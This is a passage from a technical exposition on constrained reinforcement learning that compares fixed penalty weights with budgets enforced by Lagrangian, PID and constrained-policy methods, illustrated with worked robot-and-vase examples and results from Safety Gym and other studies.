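The theorem depends on the region of possible costs and returns being convex. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) shows what can happen when it isn't, using a single number x between 0 and π/2. The task is to minimize cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε between 0 and 1. Since cos x falls and sin x rises as x increases, the answer is the largest x that the limit allows. If ε is 0.5, then x is π/6 and cos x is about 0.87.

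The penalised version minimises cos x + w sin x. For any weight w below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is 1 and exceeds the limit. For any weight above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, where sin x is 0 but cos x is 1, its worst possible value. At a weight of exactly 1, these two points tie. No weight therefore puts the minimum at π/6. The standard formula for the Lagrange multiplier gives a weight of about 0.58, but at that weight π/6 maximises the penalised total instead of minimising it.

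Randomising would remove the dent. Choosing x = 0 half the time and x = π/2 the other half gives an average of 0.5 for both sin x and cos x, which meets the limit on average and improves on 0.87. The theorem of Paternain and colleagues holds because an agent that can use any policy can always mix in this way.

Agents that use neural networks often can't mix policies. Suppose the vase stands directly ahead of a robot, and the best policy is to pass on the left half the time and on the right half the time. Many networks output one steering angle, plus some random variation around it. Such a network can send the robot left or right but can't split its choices evenly between the two, and if it outputs the average angle, the robot hits the vase. Averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't generally average their behaviour either. The set of policies that a network can represent may therefore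 not be convex, even if the full set of policies is.

Paternain and colleagues show that the damage is limited if the network is flexible enough. Suppose it can imitate any policy to within ε, where ε is now the total error in the action probabilities in the worst state. The gap is then at most

(B₀ + WB) × ε / (1 − γ)

where B₀ is the largest possible reward in one step, B is the largest possible cost, and W is the sum of the optimal weights for a slightly stricter version of the problem. With γ = 0.99, the error counts a hundredfold, and large weights increase the bound further. In a test on a grid with a safe bridge and a shorter, unsafe one, they made the policy coarser by forcing it to treat neighbouring squares alike. The gap grew, and with the coarsest version the agent couldn't learn a successful policy. They acknowledge that most networks in the literature don't meet their assumption,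 because they output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance.

One remedy is to keep several trained networks and draw one at random at the start of each run. This restores the mixing, although Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider it impractical to store a long sequence of networks. The designer may also not know that she needs a remedy. Ramirez and colleagues point out that checking for a dent in the trade-off curve near the budget requires finding that part of the curve, which means solving the constrained problem.

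### The weight depends on the room

In many problems there are no dents or awkward ties, and some weight works well, but the designer still has to find it. Suppose a shortcut is worth 10 more than the safe route and breaks the vase with probability 0.2. The robot avoids the shortcut only if the expected penalty, 0.2 times the weight, exceeds 10, so the weight has to be above 50. In another room, the shortcut is worth 20 more and breaks the vase with probability 0.01, so the weight has to be above 2,000. If the designer chooses a weight of 60 after testing in the first room, the robot will take the shortcut every time in the second, where the expected penalty is 0.6.

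The designer can set the same budget of zero in both rooms without knowing what the short cut is worth or how likely it is to break the vase. The agent still has to find this out during training, which may be slow or expensive. In the second room, the short cut would break the vase only about once in a hundred attempts, so the agent could use it many times before it had any evidence of the danger.

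She might try to avoid the problem with an enormous weight. This is reasonable if the budget is zero and a safe way to do the task exists. If the budget is positive, an enormous weight can be far too strict. At a weight of 2,500, a robot refuses a delivery worth 1 with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a breakage, because the expected penalty is 2.5. A budget of one breakage per thousand runs would allow that delivery.

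The weight also depends on the reward's units. Rescaling the rewards from dollars to cents means every weight has to be a hundred times larger, but a budget of one broken vase in a thousand runs stays the same. Ramirez and colleagues add that a designer with several constraints has to choose all the weights together, since each affects the balance among the others.

### Separating safety from reward

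Ray and colleagues argue more broadly for keeping safety requirements out of the reward, partly because no formula yields the correct weight before training. In the room with the vase, no weight corresponds to "one in a thousand". Every weight above 1.39 leads to no breakages, so nobody can tell from a robot's perfect record which weight produced it. A designer who knows all the transition probabilities could calculate suitable weights, but she could then solve the constrained problem directly.

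Their second argument is that a fixed penalty weight might eventually produce a safe policy, but it doesn't express a requirement to stay safe while the agent is learning. A constraint can express that requirement, but doesn't by itself ensure that the agent meets it.

They also argue that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the cost further does not meaningfully improve safety. For example, a robot that keeps two metres away from people may be no safer at three. A budget can be set at that point, whereas an ordinary penalty on closeness keeps pushing the robot further away, even when this interferes with its deliveries.

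A penalty can have a saturation point too, if it applies only to the excess over the budget. Ramirez and colleagues exempt this kind of penalty from their criticism. In the room with the vase, a designer could set the penalty to w times the amount by which the average number of breakages exceeds one in a thousand. Any w above 1.39 then gives exactly the right policy, without a tie. But the average depends on all of the policy's runs, so no ordinary reward for a single step can include this penalty.

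Finally, Ray and colleagues conjecture that constraints transfer between tasks better than rewards do. A reward learned for assembling one product may be little help in assembling a different one, but "do not physically strike a human" applies to both. This is plausible for conditions that general, but less so for "stay out of the kitchen", which a designer might have written for one particular home.

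### Trade-offs that people want

The main objection to constraints is that they rule out exchanges people would gladly make. Suppose the box contains medicine that somebody needs within minutes, so the short cut is worth 5,000, and the chance of breaking the vase is 1%. A budget of zero forbids the short cut. A penalty weight of 2,500, which protects the vase in both earlier rooms, permits it because the expected penalty is only 25. Most people would take the short cut here.

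Positive budgets have a related problem. Suppose a robot makes a thousand runs in each of the two earlier rooms and may break one vase in each. It can take the short cut 5 times in the first room, for a gain of 50, and 100 times in the second, for a gain of 2,000, so it gains 2,050 in total for two broken vases. If it could break both vases in the second room, it could take 200 short cuts there and gain 4,000. Under the separate budgets, a broken vase brings a gain of 50 in one room and 2,000 in the other, although the vases may be the same kind. A penalty avoids this waste by deducting the same amount for a broken vase in either room. A single budget for both rooms also avoids it, but then all the breakages happen in one home.

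Ramirez and colleagues accept part of this objection. They recommend penalties for soft preferences, for one aim among several, and for proxies without a clear threshold, where a hard limit would be more precise than the problem warrants. They reserve constraints for non-negotiable requirements, because they worry that a penalty can turn such a requirement into a preference without anyone noticing. For example, if a classifier must treat two groups equally, its developers might lower the penalty weight to gain accuracy, and the change would look like routine tuning. If they had stated a limit on the gap between the groups, they would have to raise it openly, and anyone could check whether the classifier met it.

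This argument is about accountability rather than optimisation, and it would hold even if a designer could calculate the right weight. It also depends on someone being able to say where the limit should be. A penalty suits the owner of an ordinary vase, who probably has at least a rough price in mind, but few people would name a price for an injury to a child.

### The reward hypothesis

Constrained problems look like counterexamples to the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's claim that maximising a single reward is enough for any goal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out when the hypothesis holds by considering a person's preferences between gambles whose outcomes are whole histories of what the agent observed and did. They prove that a reward for each step, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can represent these preferences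 if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms.

The first two axioms require that the person can compare any two gambles and that her preferences don't form a cycle. Under the third, independence, someone who prefers A to B must also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, and the same must hold for any other odds. Under the fourth, continuity, if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B. Under the fifth, adding the same step to the start of two histories must either shrink the preference between them by that step's discount factor or leave it unchanged.

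Limits on expected cost can violate independence. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent maximises its expected reward while keeping its expected safety score at zero or above. Option A is a coin toss between a reward of 1 with a safety score of −1 and a reward of 0 with a safety score of +1. Its expected safety score is 0, so it is allowed. Option B is a certain reward of 1 with a safety score of −1, which is not allowed, so A is better. If another coin toss mixes each of them with option C, a certain reward of 0 with a safety score of +1, both mixtures are allowed. The mixture with A has an expected reward of 0.25 and the mixture with B has 0.5, so the preference reverses. This happens because C's positive safety score offsets B's negative one.

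A budget of zero violates continuity instead. Let A be a safe run with a reward of 10, B a safe run with a reward of 1, and C a run that breaks the vase. Any gamble with a chance of C, however small, is worse than B, and A by itself is better than B, so no gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

This is consistent with the earlier result that a large enough weight can replace a budget of zero. That weight only had to work in one finite room, where the smallest risk that any deterministic policy runs is a fixed number. The axioms cover every possible gamble, including those with much smaller risks, and no single weight is large enough for all of them.

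Bowling and colleagues recount a different limit on what a reward can express, which Abel and colleagues showed in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). For some sets of acceptable policies, no reward that depends only on the current state and action makes exactly those policies optimal. For example, a visitor may enter by either of two doors but must leave by the other. A reward that makes both doors optimal for entering and both optimal for leaving also makes it optimal to use the same door twice. Later work by Abel and colleagues fixed this by adding information to the state, such as which door the visitor entered by. That fix doesn't help with a budget on average cost over many runs, because what one run may do depends on what happens in the others.

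Zahavy and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, show that a reward that stays the same over time can't express every problem in a broad class that includes constrained ones. They recast these problems as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other keeps changing the reward. Szepesvári similarly finds the reward hypothesis limiting for problems with constraints, but notes that methods for a single reward remain useful inside a procedure that keeps adjusting the weights.

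These results show that no fixed reward can replace every constraint, but they leave open whether people's wishes have the form of a budget on expected cost. Someone who finds independence compelling could take the example of Bowling and colleagues as an argument against such budgets, because they let safe runs offset unsafe ones.

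## Lagrangian methods: letting training set the weight

A designer who can state a budget usually can't say which penalty weight would enforce it. Lagrangian methods adjust the weight during training. They subtract a weighted cost from the reward, as an ordinary penalty does, but raise the weight when the agent is over budget and lower it when the agent is under. The adjusted weight is called a Lagrange multiplier, written λ. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes this approach as perhaps the most commonly used algorithm in constrained reinforcement learning.

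### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds of four steps:

1. The agent runs a batch of episodes (complete runs of the task) with its current policy.
2. The algorithm averages over the batch to estimate the policy's expected return and its expected cost C.
3. The algorithm changes the multiplier by an amount proportional to the gap between the cost and the budget d: λ ← max(0, λ + K × (C − d)).
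4. The algorithm changes the policy a little, in the direction that increases the return minus λ times the cost.

K is the multiplier's learning rate. The max keeps λ from becoming negative, because a negative λ would reward the agent for doing damage. Some versions swap the last two steps. Almost any reinforcement learning algorithm can carry out step 4, because for a given λ the penalised reward is an ordinary reward.

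Suppose a robot delivers boxes in a cluttered room. If it drives faster, it delivers more boxes but bumps into the furniture more often. Let its return be 10C − C²/2, where C is the average number of bumps per run. Without a penalty, the robot does best with 10 bumps, for a return of 50. The budget is 4 bumps, which limits the return to 32. With a multiplier of λ, the penalised score is highest at 10 − λ bumps, so the multiplier that brings the robot to 4 bumps is 6.

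The algorithm starts with λ = 0 and, without these formulas, has to find λ = 6 from the bumps it counts. In the table, K is 1, and step 4 moves the policy halfway from its current number of bumps to the best number at the new multiplier.

| Round | Bumps per run | Gap to the budget | New multiplier | Best number of bumps at that multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | +6 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | +3 | 9 | 1 |
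| 3 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 3.25 | −0.75 | 5.25 | 4.75 |
| 7 | 4 | 0 | 5.25 | 4.75 |
| 8 | 4.375 | +0.375 | 5.625 | 4.375 |

The multiplier reaches 6 in the first round, but the policy takes time to respond. In round 2 the robot still bumps the furniture 7 times, so the multiplier rises to 9. In round 3 the robot is exactly on budget, but the multiplier is 50% too high, so the robot becomes more cautious than the budget requires. The multiplier then falls too far, to 5.25, and by round 8 the robot is slightly over budget again. Each swing is a quarter the size of the one before, so the bumps settle at 4 and the multiplier at 6.

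### Slowing the multiplier down

The overshoot happens because the multiplier moves before the policy has caught up, so one remedy is to move the multiplier more slowly. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (RCPO), Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) update the critic, a network that predicts the penalised return from each state, fastest. The policy changes more slowly, and the multiplier changes slowest of all, so it is nearly constant while the policy adapts to it. Tessler and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to a feasible policy if every policy at which the cost has a local minimum is feasible. Otherwise training could get stuck at an over-budget policy whose cost no small change would reduce.

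RCPO also extends the method to more kinds of limit. A critic needs a cost that adds up from step to step, and some limits, such as one on the probability of crashing, don't have that form. RCPO trains the policy and the critic on a discounted sum of step-by-step penalties, but adjusts the multiplier using the original limit. If the discounted sum understates the true cost, the multiplier keeps rising until the true cost is within the limit.

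In one experiment by Tessler and colleagues, six simulated robots had to keep their average motor torque below 25% to make the motors last longer. With RCPO they ended between 15.2% and 26.7%, and three of the six were slightly over the limit. A fixed penalty weight of 0.1 was too small for a swimming robot, which used 32.8%, and far too large for a running one, which scored −0.4, compared with 1,547 under RCPO. On a two-legged walker, RCPO used 25.2% torque and scored only 592, while an agent with no penalty used 24.6% and scored 3,364. A limit that the agent meets without a penalty should not lower its score, so the drop must come from the training procedure.

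A slow multiplier also doesn't protect the furniture early in training. Stooke and colleagues point out that the agent may go through many policies that violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

### Damping the oscillation

Stooke and colleagues take a remedy from control engineering. The multiplier in step 3, they note, is a running total of all past gaps, which engineers call integral control. The total can't start to fall until the cost is below the budget, and by then the multiplier is too high. In one of their runs, with a simulated four-legged robot, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind.

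The standard cure is to add two more terms, which makes a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

λ = K_P × (C − d) + K_I × (running total of the gaps) + K_D × (rise in C since the last round)

If the result is negative, λ is 0. The proportional term responds to the current gap and disappears when the gap does. The derivative term responds to a rising cost even when the robot is still within budget. It is zero when the cost is falling, so it doesn't slow the decrease.

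With K_P and K_I both 1 and no derivative term, the robot's bump count in the cluttered room goes from 10 to 5, 3.5, 3.75 and 3.875 over the first five rounds. The multiplier starts at 12, drops to 8, and stays at 6 from the third round on. The robot exceeds its budget of 4 bumps only in the first two rounds.

In tests on four simulated environments, the proportional term reduced total violations during training across a wide range of values for K_I. In the one environment where Stooke and colleagues plotted the trade-off, it also gave higher returns for the same amount of violation. A large K_I could remove the oscillation without the proportional term, but then the multiplier jumped between extremes from round to round and the agent's returns were lower. *Saute RL* (2022), however, reports no significant difference between PID control and a plain multiplier, even after a lot of tuning,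 and on one of its tasks, a simulated reaching arm, none of the Lagrangian methods converged.

Like a fixed weight, the right multiplier depends on the reward's units. If the designer switches from dollars to cents, a controller with the old settings takes far longer to reach the right multiplier. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the cost's influence on each policy update to match the reward's. In a test with a simple robot, training then went almost identically whether they divided the rewards by ten, left them alone or multiplied them by ten.

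### The augmented Lagrangian

*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) shows that the proportional term, besides damping oscillations, has the same effect as the squared penalty in the augmented Lagrangian method. That method, which dates from 1969, adds the penalty (c/2) × (C − d)² to the usual multiplier term. Following the slope of this penalty gives the cost an extra weight of c × (C − d), which is exactly the weight that a proportional term with K_P = c adds.

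If the cost must equal the budget, the two methods therefore produce the same sequence of policies, as long as their starting multipliers correspond and each multiplier update comes with a single policy update. If the cost only has to stay at or below the budget, the sequences differ, but under standard conditions both methods can settle at the same solutions.

The squared penalty matters when the trade-off curve has a dent. In the earlier example with cos x and sin x, the penalised total at the standard multiplier has a maximum at the solution, x = π/6. Adding 5 × (sin x − 0.5)² to it turns the maximum into a minimum. The trade-off curve of a network that can't mix two policies may have dents like this, and a proportional term can then make training settle at solutions where it wouldn't settle with a plain multiplier.

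The proportional term has to be large enough to do this, but making it too large slows training. The right size depends on the solution, which the designer doesn't have yet, so she still has to tune the term. The match with the augmented Lagrangian also no longer holds if the algorithm updates the policy several times for each multiplier update. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the augmented Lagrangian itself in that case. Stooke and colleagues built their controller on PPO, a standard training algorithm that usually makes several policy updates per batch, so these guarantees probably don't cover their experiments.

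### Limiting each update

A multiplier responds to violations that have already happened. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO; Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) aims to keep every policy close to the budget throughout training. At each update, CPO uses data from the current policy to estimate how small changes would affect the return and the cost. It then picks the policy with the highest estimated return among those whose estimated cost is within budget and whose action probabilities are close to the current ones. It recalculates the penalty weight each time, so there is no running total to overshoot.

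The estimates assume that the new policy will visit the same states as the old one. This is nearly true if the policy changes very little, and Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how wrong it can be. After an update, the expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

where δ is the largest permitted change in the policy, measured by the average KL divergence, a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. To find ε, suppose the agent chooses one action with the new policy and then goes back to the old one. The most this can change the expected future cost, in any state, is ε.

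The guarantee is weak for typical settings. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400ε. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound is uninformative once ε exceeds about 0.07. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that would never exceed the budget if the algorithm could compute its terms exactly, but they expect its steps to be too small in practice.

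### Safety Gym

In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei compared CPO with plain Lagrangian methods on Safety Gym. Its 18 environments with constraints combine three simulated robots (a simple point robot, a car and a four-legged walker), three tasks (reaching a goal, pressing a button and pushing a box) and two densities of hazards, which include forbidden areas, moving objects and fragile vases. The layout changes in every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the constraint allowed an average of up to 25 steps with unsafe contact per episode.

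Ray and colleagues recorded the return and cost at the end of training, along with the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over all of training. They ranked any agent that ended over budget below any agent that met the budget. The table gives averages over all 18 environments, as fractions of the result for PPO without constraints. TRPO is another standard training algorithm, and "excess cost" is the amount by which the final cost exceeds the budget.

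| Method | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO removed only about two fifths of the excess cost, while the simple Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of it. This contradicted the results of the original CPO paper, which Achiam also co-wrote. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's shortfall to approximation errors and infer that these environments are harder than the earlier ones. They also left out a learned failure predictor that the original experiments used, and they caution that their hand-tuning may not show any of the algorithms at its best.

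The multipliers met the budget, but the return was much lower. With the four-legged robot, the two versions earned 0% and 5% of what unconstrained PPO earned. The task could be learned, since unconstrained PPO and TRPO had both taught the robot to walk. A robot that hardly moves can easily meet a collision budget, so a low cost means little unless the return is considered too.

The last column shows how much harm the agents did over the whole of training. Agents trained with a multiplier still had about a quarter as many unsafe contacts as the unconstrained agent. Ray and colleagues consider this partly unavoidable for algorithms that have no model of their surroundings and don't reuse old data, which have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

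Stooke and colleagues later claimed the best results on Safety Gym for their controller. The experiments in *Saute RL* show that some results can still be far worse than the average. On a task where a car drives to a goal, PID control had an average cost of 13.7 during training, but the worst tenth of the results were at 48 or more and the worst hundredth at 83 or more. The corresponding figures for a plain multiplier with TRPO were 16.7, 51 and 64. The method proposed in *Saute RL*, which aims for safety in almost every run instead of on average, had an average cost of 0.2 and a cost of zero at both the worst-tenth and worst-hundredth thresholds.

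### Keeping the multiplier running

In the cluttered room, the multiplier and the policy both settled because a slightly higher multiplier made the robot slightly more careful. In the room with the vase, the best route changes abruptly at a multiplier of 1.39. If the budget is one broken vase in a thousand runs, the multiplier rises and falls around 1.39 for as long as training lasts, and the policy switches back and forth between routes. If the designer stops training when the multiplier is just below 1.39, the robot will break the vase on every run.

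Calvo-Fullana and colleagues demonstrate this with the monitoring problem of the previous section, where training keeps switching between policies that each neglect some part of the task. The requirements hold on average over training, but no single policy along the way meets them, so one can't stop training at some round and claim that the current policy is close to optimal.

One solution is to keep updating the multiplier after training. The multiplier becomes part of the state, alongside the positions of the robot and the furniture, and a single policy is trained to act well for a wide range of multipliers. During deployment, the agent measures its costs and updates the multiplier as before, but the network no longer changes. The multiplier therefore records how far the agent has fallen short of its constraints.

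Suppose the robot in the room with the vase updates its multiplier after every run. A broken vase raises the multiplier by 0.999K, and a run without a breakage lowers it by 0.001K. 999 safe runs therefore cancel one breakage, and the robot breaks one vase in a thousand runs without any random draws.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages meet the requirements with probability 1 if some policy meets every requirement with room to spare. The average reward falls short of the best possible by at most ηB²/2, where η is the multiplier's step size and B is the largest possible gap between cost and budget in one step. In a test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and it did so in all 100 runs.

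The new policy also switches faster. With ordinary Lagrangian training on the monitoring problem, the policy switched about 8,000 rounds after the multiplier made switching the better choice, because the network had to relearn its behaviour each time. The shortfall kept growing during that delay. A policy that takes the multiplier as an input can switch at the next update.

The approach requires the agent to measure its costs during deployment, which may be harder than in a simulator. It also suits shortfalls that the agent can make up later. An agent that has neglected a region can spend more time there, but one that has broken a vase can't repair it by driving more carefully afterwards.

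### Rare accidents and impossible budgets

Step 3 uses an estimate of the cost, and the estimate is poor when accidents are rare. Suppose the budget is one broken vase in a thousand runs and the robot breaks one in a hundred. A batch of 30 runs, the size that Ray and colleagues used for their simpler robots, has about a 74% chance of containing no breakage. The multiplier therefore falls after roughly three batches out of four, even though the robot breaks ten times too many vases. A batch with a breakage raises the multiplier by much more than a batch without one lowers it, so it rises on average, but a single update is very weak evidence of how safe the robot is.

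Larger batches or smaller steps reduce the noise but also slow the response, so the robot breaks more vases before the penalty takes effect. A proportional or derivative term reacts directly to each new estimate, which makes the noise worse, so Stooke and colleagues smooth both terms. Safety Gym hardly tests this difficulty, because an agent exactly on its budget of 25 makes about 750 unsafe contacts in a batch of 30 episodes, which is plenty for a good estimate.

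The multiplier also fails when no policy can meet the budget. Suppose visitors push the robot into the furniture twice per run whatever it does, and the budget is one bump. With K = 1, the multiplier rises by at least 1 every round and passes 1,000 after a thousand rounds. By then the deliveries hardly count, and the robot does whatever brings the bumps down to two, even if that means standing still. If the visitors then leave, the gap can't go below −1, so the multiplier falls by at most 1 per round and needs about another thousand rounds to come back down. Control engineers call this integral windup.

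A designer can stop the multiplier from rising endlessly by capping it, as Tessler and colleagues allow for in RCPO. Once the multiplier reaches the cap, the method becomes a fixed penalty, and the agent may stay over budget indefinitely. Stooke and colleagues instead divide the whole penalised objective by 1 + λ, which keeps a large multiplier from causing wild changes to the policy. The reward's share of the objective still shrinks towards zero if the multiplier keeps growing.

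When the budget is zero, the cost can never be below it, so a plain multiplier can rise but never fall. This is harmless if the robot has a safe way to do its task, since any large enough weight then makes the right policies score highest. On the slippery floor, a budget of zero requires the robot to stop delivering. Each broken vase raises the multiplier a little until it does, but the robot may break many vases first.

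## Penalties and constraints compared in experiments

On Safety Gym, Lagrangian methods kept agents close to their constraint limits but gave up most of the return. To decide whether to use one, a designer needs to know how it compares with penalty weights she chooses herself. Several research groups have tried both approaches on the same tasks.

### Searching for weights

Roy and colleagues study computer-controlled characters for video games. In their Arena, a small game world, a character has to reach a goal while meeting up to three conditions. It should look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. The character gets a small reward for progress towards the goal and a larger one for reaching it. Each step that breaks a condition subtracts that condition's penalty weight from the reward.

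The researchers tried seven values for each weight, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, and trained one agent for every combination. This took 7 agents for one condition, 49 for two and 343 for all three. They trained each agent for 3 million steps and then tested it on 1,000 episodes.

When the marker condition was the only one, all seven agents met it and many also navigated well, since looking at a marker hardly interferes with walking. Lava is often in the way, and when the researchers added the lava condition, only 2 of the 49 agents met both conditions and still did the task well. One had weights of 0.10 and 2.0, and the other had 0.25 and 1.0. With all three conditions, none of the 343 agents succeeded.

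Each new condition multiplies the number of combinations by seven, so a search over five conditions would need 16,807 training runs. An experienced engineer would search more efficiently, and Roy and colleagues accept that expertise would ease the burden somewhat. The search may also have missed suitable weights, because the grid was coarse and each combination had only one training run, so some good weights could have failed through bad luck.

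### Budgets as frequencies

A constraint saves the designer this search only if she can choose the budget without another search, which isn't always easy. Roy and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which researchers first had to train an unconstrained agent to find out which budgets were reasonable.

They avoid this step with indicator costs, which are 1 at every step where a given behaviour occurs and 0 at every other step. Dividing the expected total cost by the total weight of all the steps gives the share of time the agent spends on that behaviour:

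E[C | π] / (1 + γ + γ² + …) = share of discounted time in which the behaviour occurs

The requirement "stay out of lava 99% of the time" becomes a cost budget of 0.01. In practice, Roy and colleagues count every step in a batch equally when they compare costs with budgets, so the designer can read the budget as an ordinary frequency.

A constraint can also easily be changed to require the opposite behaviour, by replacing the indicator with 1 minus the indicator. Reversing the sign of a penalty in the reward, however, can have side effects. An agent that receives a bonus at every step may delay reaching the goal to collect more bonuses, while one that is penalised at every step may try to end the episode early.

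These frequencies suit behaviour that lasts, such as looking at a marker or speeding. They are less suitable for a vase, which breaks in a single step, because a limit of 1% of steps would allow one broken vase every hundred steps. An agent can also lower a frequency by taking extra steps. If its route takes 50 steps and one of them is in lava, it exceeds the 1% limit, but it can meet the limit by wandering outside the lava for another 50 steps.

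### Five conditions at once

Roy and colleagues then trained constrained agents in the Arena with two more conditions, a speed limit and a limit on time spent off the ground. The agents learned to reach the goal while meeting any one of the five conditions, but an agent trained under all five at once met every condition and failed the task entirely. It had settled on a trivial behaviour, and it couldn't make progress towards the goal without temporarily breaking some of the conditions.

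Part of the solution was to normalise the multipliers so that they and the weight on the reward always add up to 1:

λₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

With normalised multipliers, training adjusts the numbers z₁ to z_K, and the reward gets the remaining weight. To test this, the researchers banned an agent from touching the ground for 7.5 million steps, an impossible requirement, and then replaced the ban with a limit it could meet. An ordinary multiplier grew throughout the ban until the agent's performance collapsed, but training remained stable with normalised multipliers.

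When there are many constraints, normalising gives the reward very little weight until the agent has met them all. Roy and colleagues therefore added a success constraint, which required the agent to reach its goal in at least 99% of episodes. The agent then learned to navigate while meeting all five conditions. It learned much faster when they made the success constraint a "bootstrap constraint", whose multiplier also serves as the weight on the main reward whenever it is larger than the reward's usual weight. The small rewards for progress then guide the agent towards the goal even while it is still breaking other conditions.

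The same method worked in OpenWorld, a much larger game map with buildings, lava and 50 pads that throw the character into the air. The agent met four conditions and completed its task after up to 50 million training steps.

In the Arena, a constrained agent needed 10 million steps to satisfy five conditions, while the grid search used about a billion steps on three conditions and found no weights that satisfied them. This favours constraints, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because each agent with fixed weights trained for less than a third as long as the constrained one. The constrained agent also failed until the researchers saw what was wrong and added the constraint on success. Still, a designer can write down a requirement like "reach the goal in 99% of episodes" before any training, and can rarely do the same for a penalty weight.

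### Twenty weights and twenty step sizes

Ramirez and colleagues measured how much effort tuning took in two classification tasks, in which a model learns to sort examples into categories. These tasks are much simpler than reinforcement learning because the data are fixed and the model does not have to explore.

In one task, a model had to sort 400 points into two equally large classes while giving class 0 an average predicted probability of at least 70%. Only half the points belong to class 0, so the model must lose some accuracy to meet this condition. The researchers tried 20 values between 0 and 100 as fixed penalty weights, then tried the same values as step sizes, which control how quickly a Lagrange multiplier changes. The table shows the average predicted probability of class 0 for some of these values.

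| Value | As a penalty weight | As a multiplier step size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 70% |
| 1 | 54% | 70% |
| 2.15 | 75% | 70% |
| 4.6 | 89% | 70% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 70% |

None of the 20 penalty weights produced a model within a percentage point of the target, while 15 of the 20 step sizes did. The five smallest step sizes failed because the multiplier grew too slowly. The models that hit the target were 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the closest penalised model, which overshot the target, reaching 75%.

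The successful multipliers all ended between 1.83 and 1.86, so a fixed weight in that range might have worked too, but the grid tested nothing between 1 and 2.15. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search may well find a suitable weight, and a designer could probably get close to it with a few more runs. The experiment does show that the step size is much easier to choose. The largest one that worked was over 40,000 times the smallest, whereas the weight had to fall between two neighbouring grid values.

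The other task was to train a network to recognise handwritten digits with at most half of its connections active. The researchers searched for a penalty weight by repeatedly narrowing the range, and needed seven training runs to get within a percentage point of the target. They cite earlier work in which a constrained method needed only one run. Each run took about eight minutes, so the search took about an hour. Using a multiplier added less than 2% to the time of a run. Ramirez and colleagues warn that overshooting such a target can hurt performance, but their results show no sign of this. All seven networks classified at least 99.96% of the training examples correctly, including one with only a quarter of its connections active.

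It isn't clear how far these results apply to reinforcement learning. Bad guesses waste more time there, because a run can take days instead of minutes. But multipliers are also harder to adjust correctly, because they depend on noisy estimates of the cost, while the model that sorted the 400 points could compute its cost exactly at every update.

Two recent experiments suggest that fixed penalty weights are hard to control. In *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025), a team of agents had to collect data and then move to assigned end positions. The agents finished in an average of 18.1 steps when trained with a Lagrangian penalty, 27.8 with no penalty for failing to finish, and 105.8 with a large fixed penalty. A designer who sets a very large penalty to be safe may therefore do worse than one who uses none, though a moderate fixed penalty might have done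 better than either.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports experiments with nine penalty weights for entering lava, from 0 to 1. The training algorithm compares runs within a group and rescales their scores. When the researchers added the penalties to the reward before this rescaling, even a weight of 0.01 brought visits to lava close to their minimum, with or without a penalty for a low battery. When they rescaled the reward and each penalty separately before combining them, the weights had a more gradual effect. The effect of a weight therefore depends on details of the training algorithm that a designer might overlook.

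### Experiments that favour penalties

Other researchers have found that penalties do better. Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, argue that the usual collision cost gives a robot too little information. The cost is 1 when the robot hits something and 0 otherwise, so the robot has to collide many times to learn where the danger begins.

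They instead wrote rules such as "if there is an obstacle close in front, do not go forward". When a rule applies, their algorithm samples many similar situations, checks how often the current policy would break the rule in them, and subtracts that fraction from the reward as a penalty. They tested simulated wheeled robots in a room the robots hadn't seen during training. The robots could pass through obstacles, but each collision counted as a cost. All four methods in the table use PPO, the standard training algorithm from the Safety Gym experiments.

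| Method | Goals reached | Collision cost |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty or constraint | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| Penalty for each collision | 6.4 | 25.5 |
| Penalty for breaking the rules | 7.7 | 17.9 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 2.5 | 18.2 |

The robot with the rule-based penalty reached three times as many goals as the robot with the multiplier, with about as many collisions. But its penalty drew on hand-written rules that the multiplier lacked. The simple collision penalty is a fairer comparison for the multiplier, since in both cases the robot learns only from collisions. The robot with that penalty reached two and a half times as many goals as the robot with the multiplier and had 40% more collisions.

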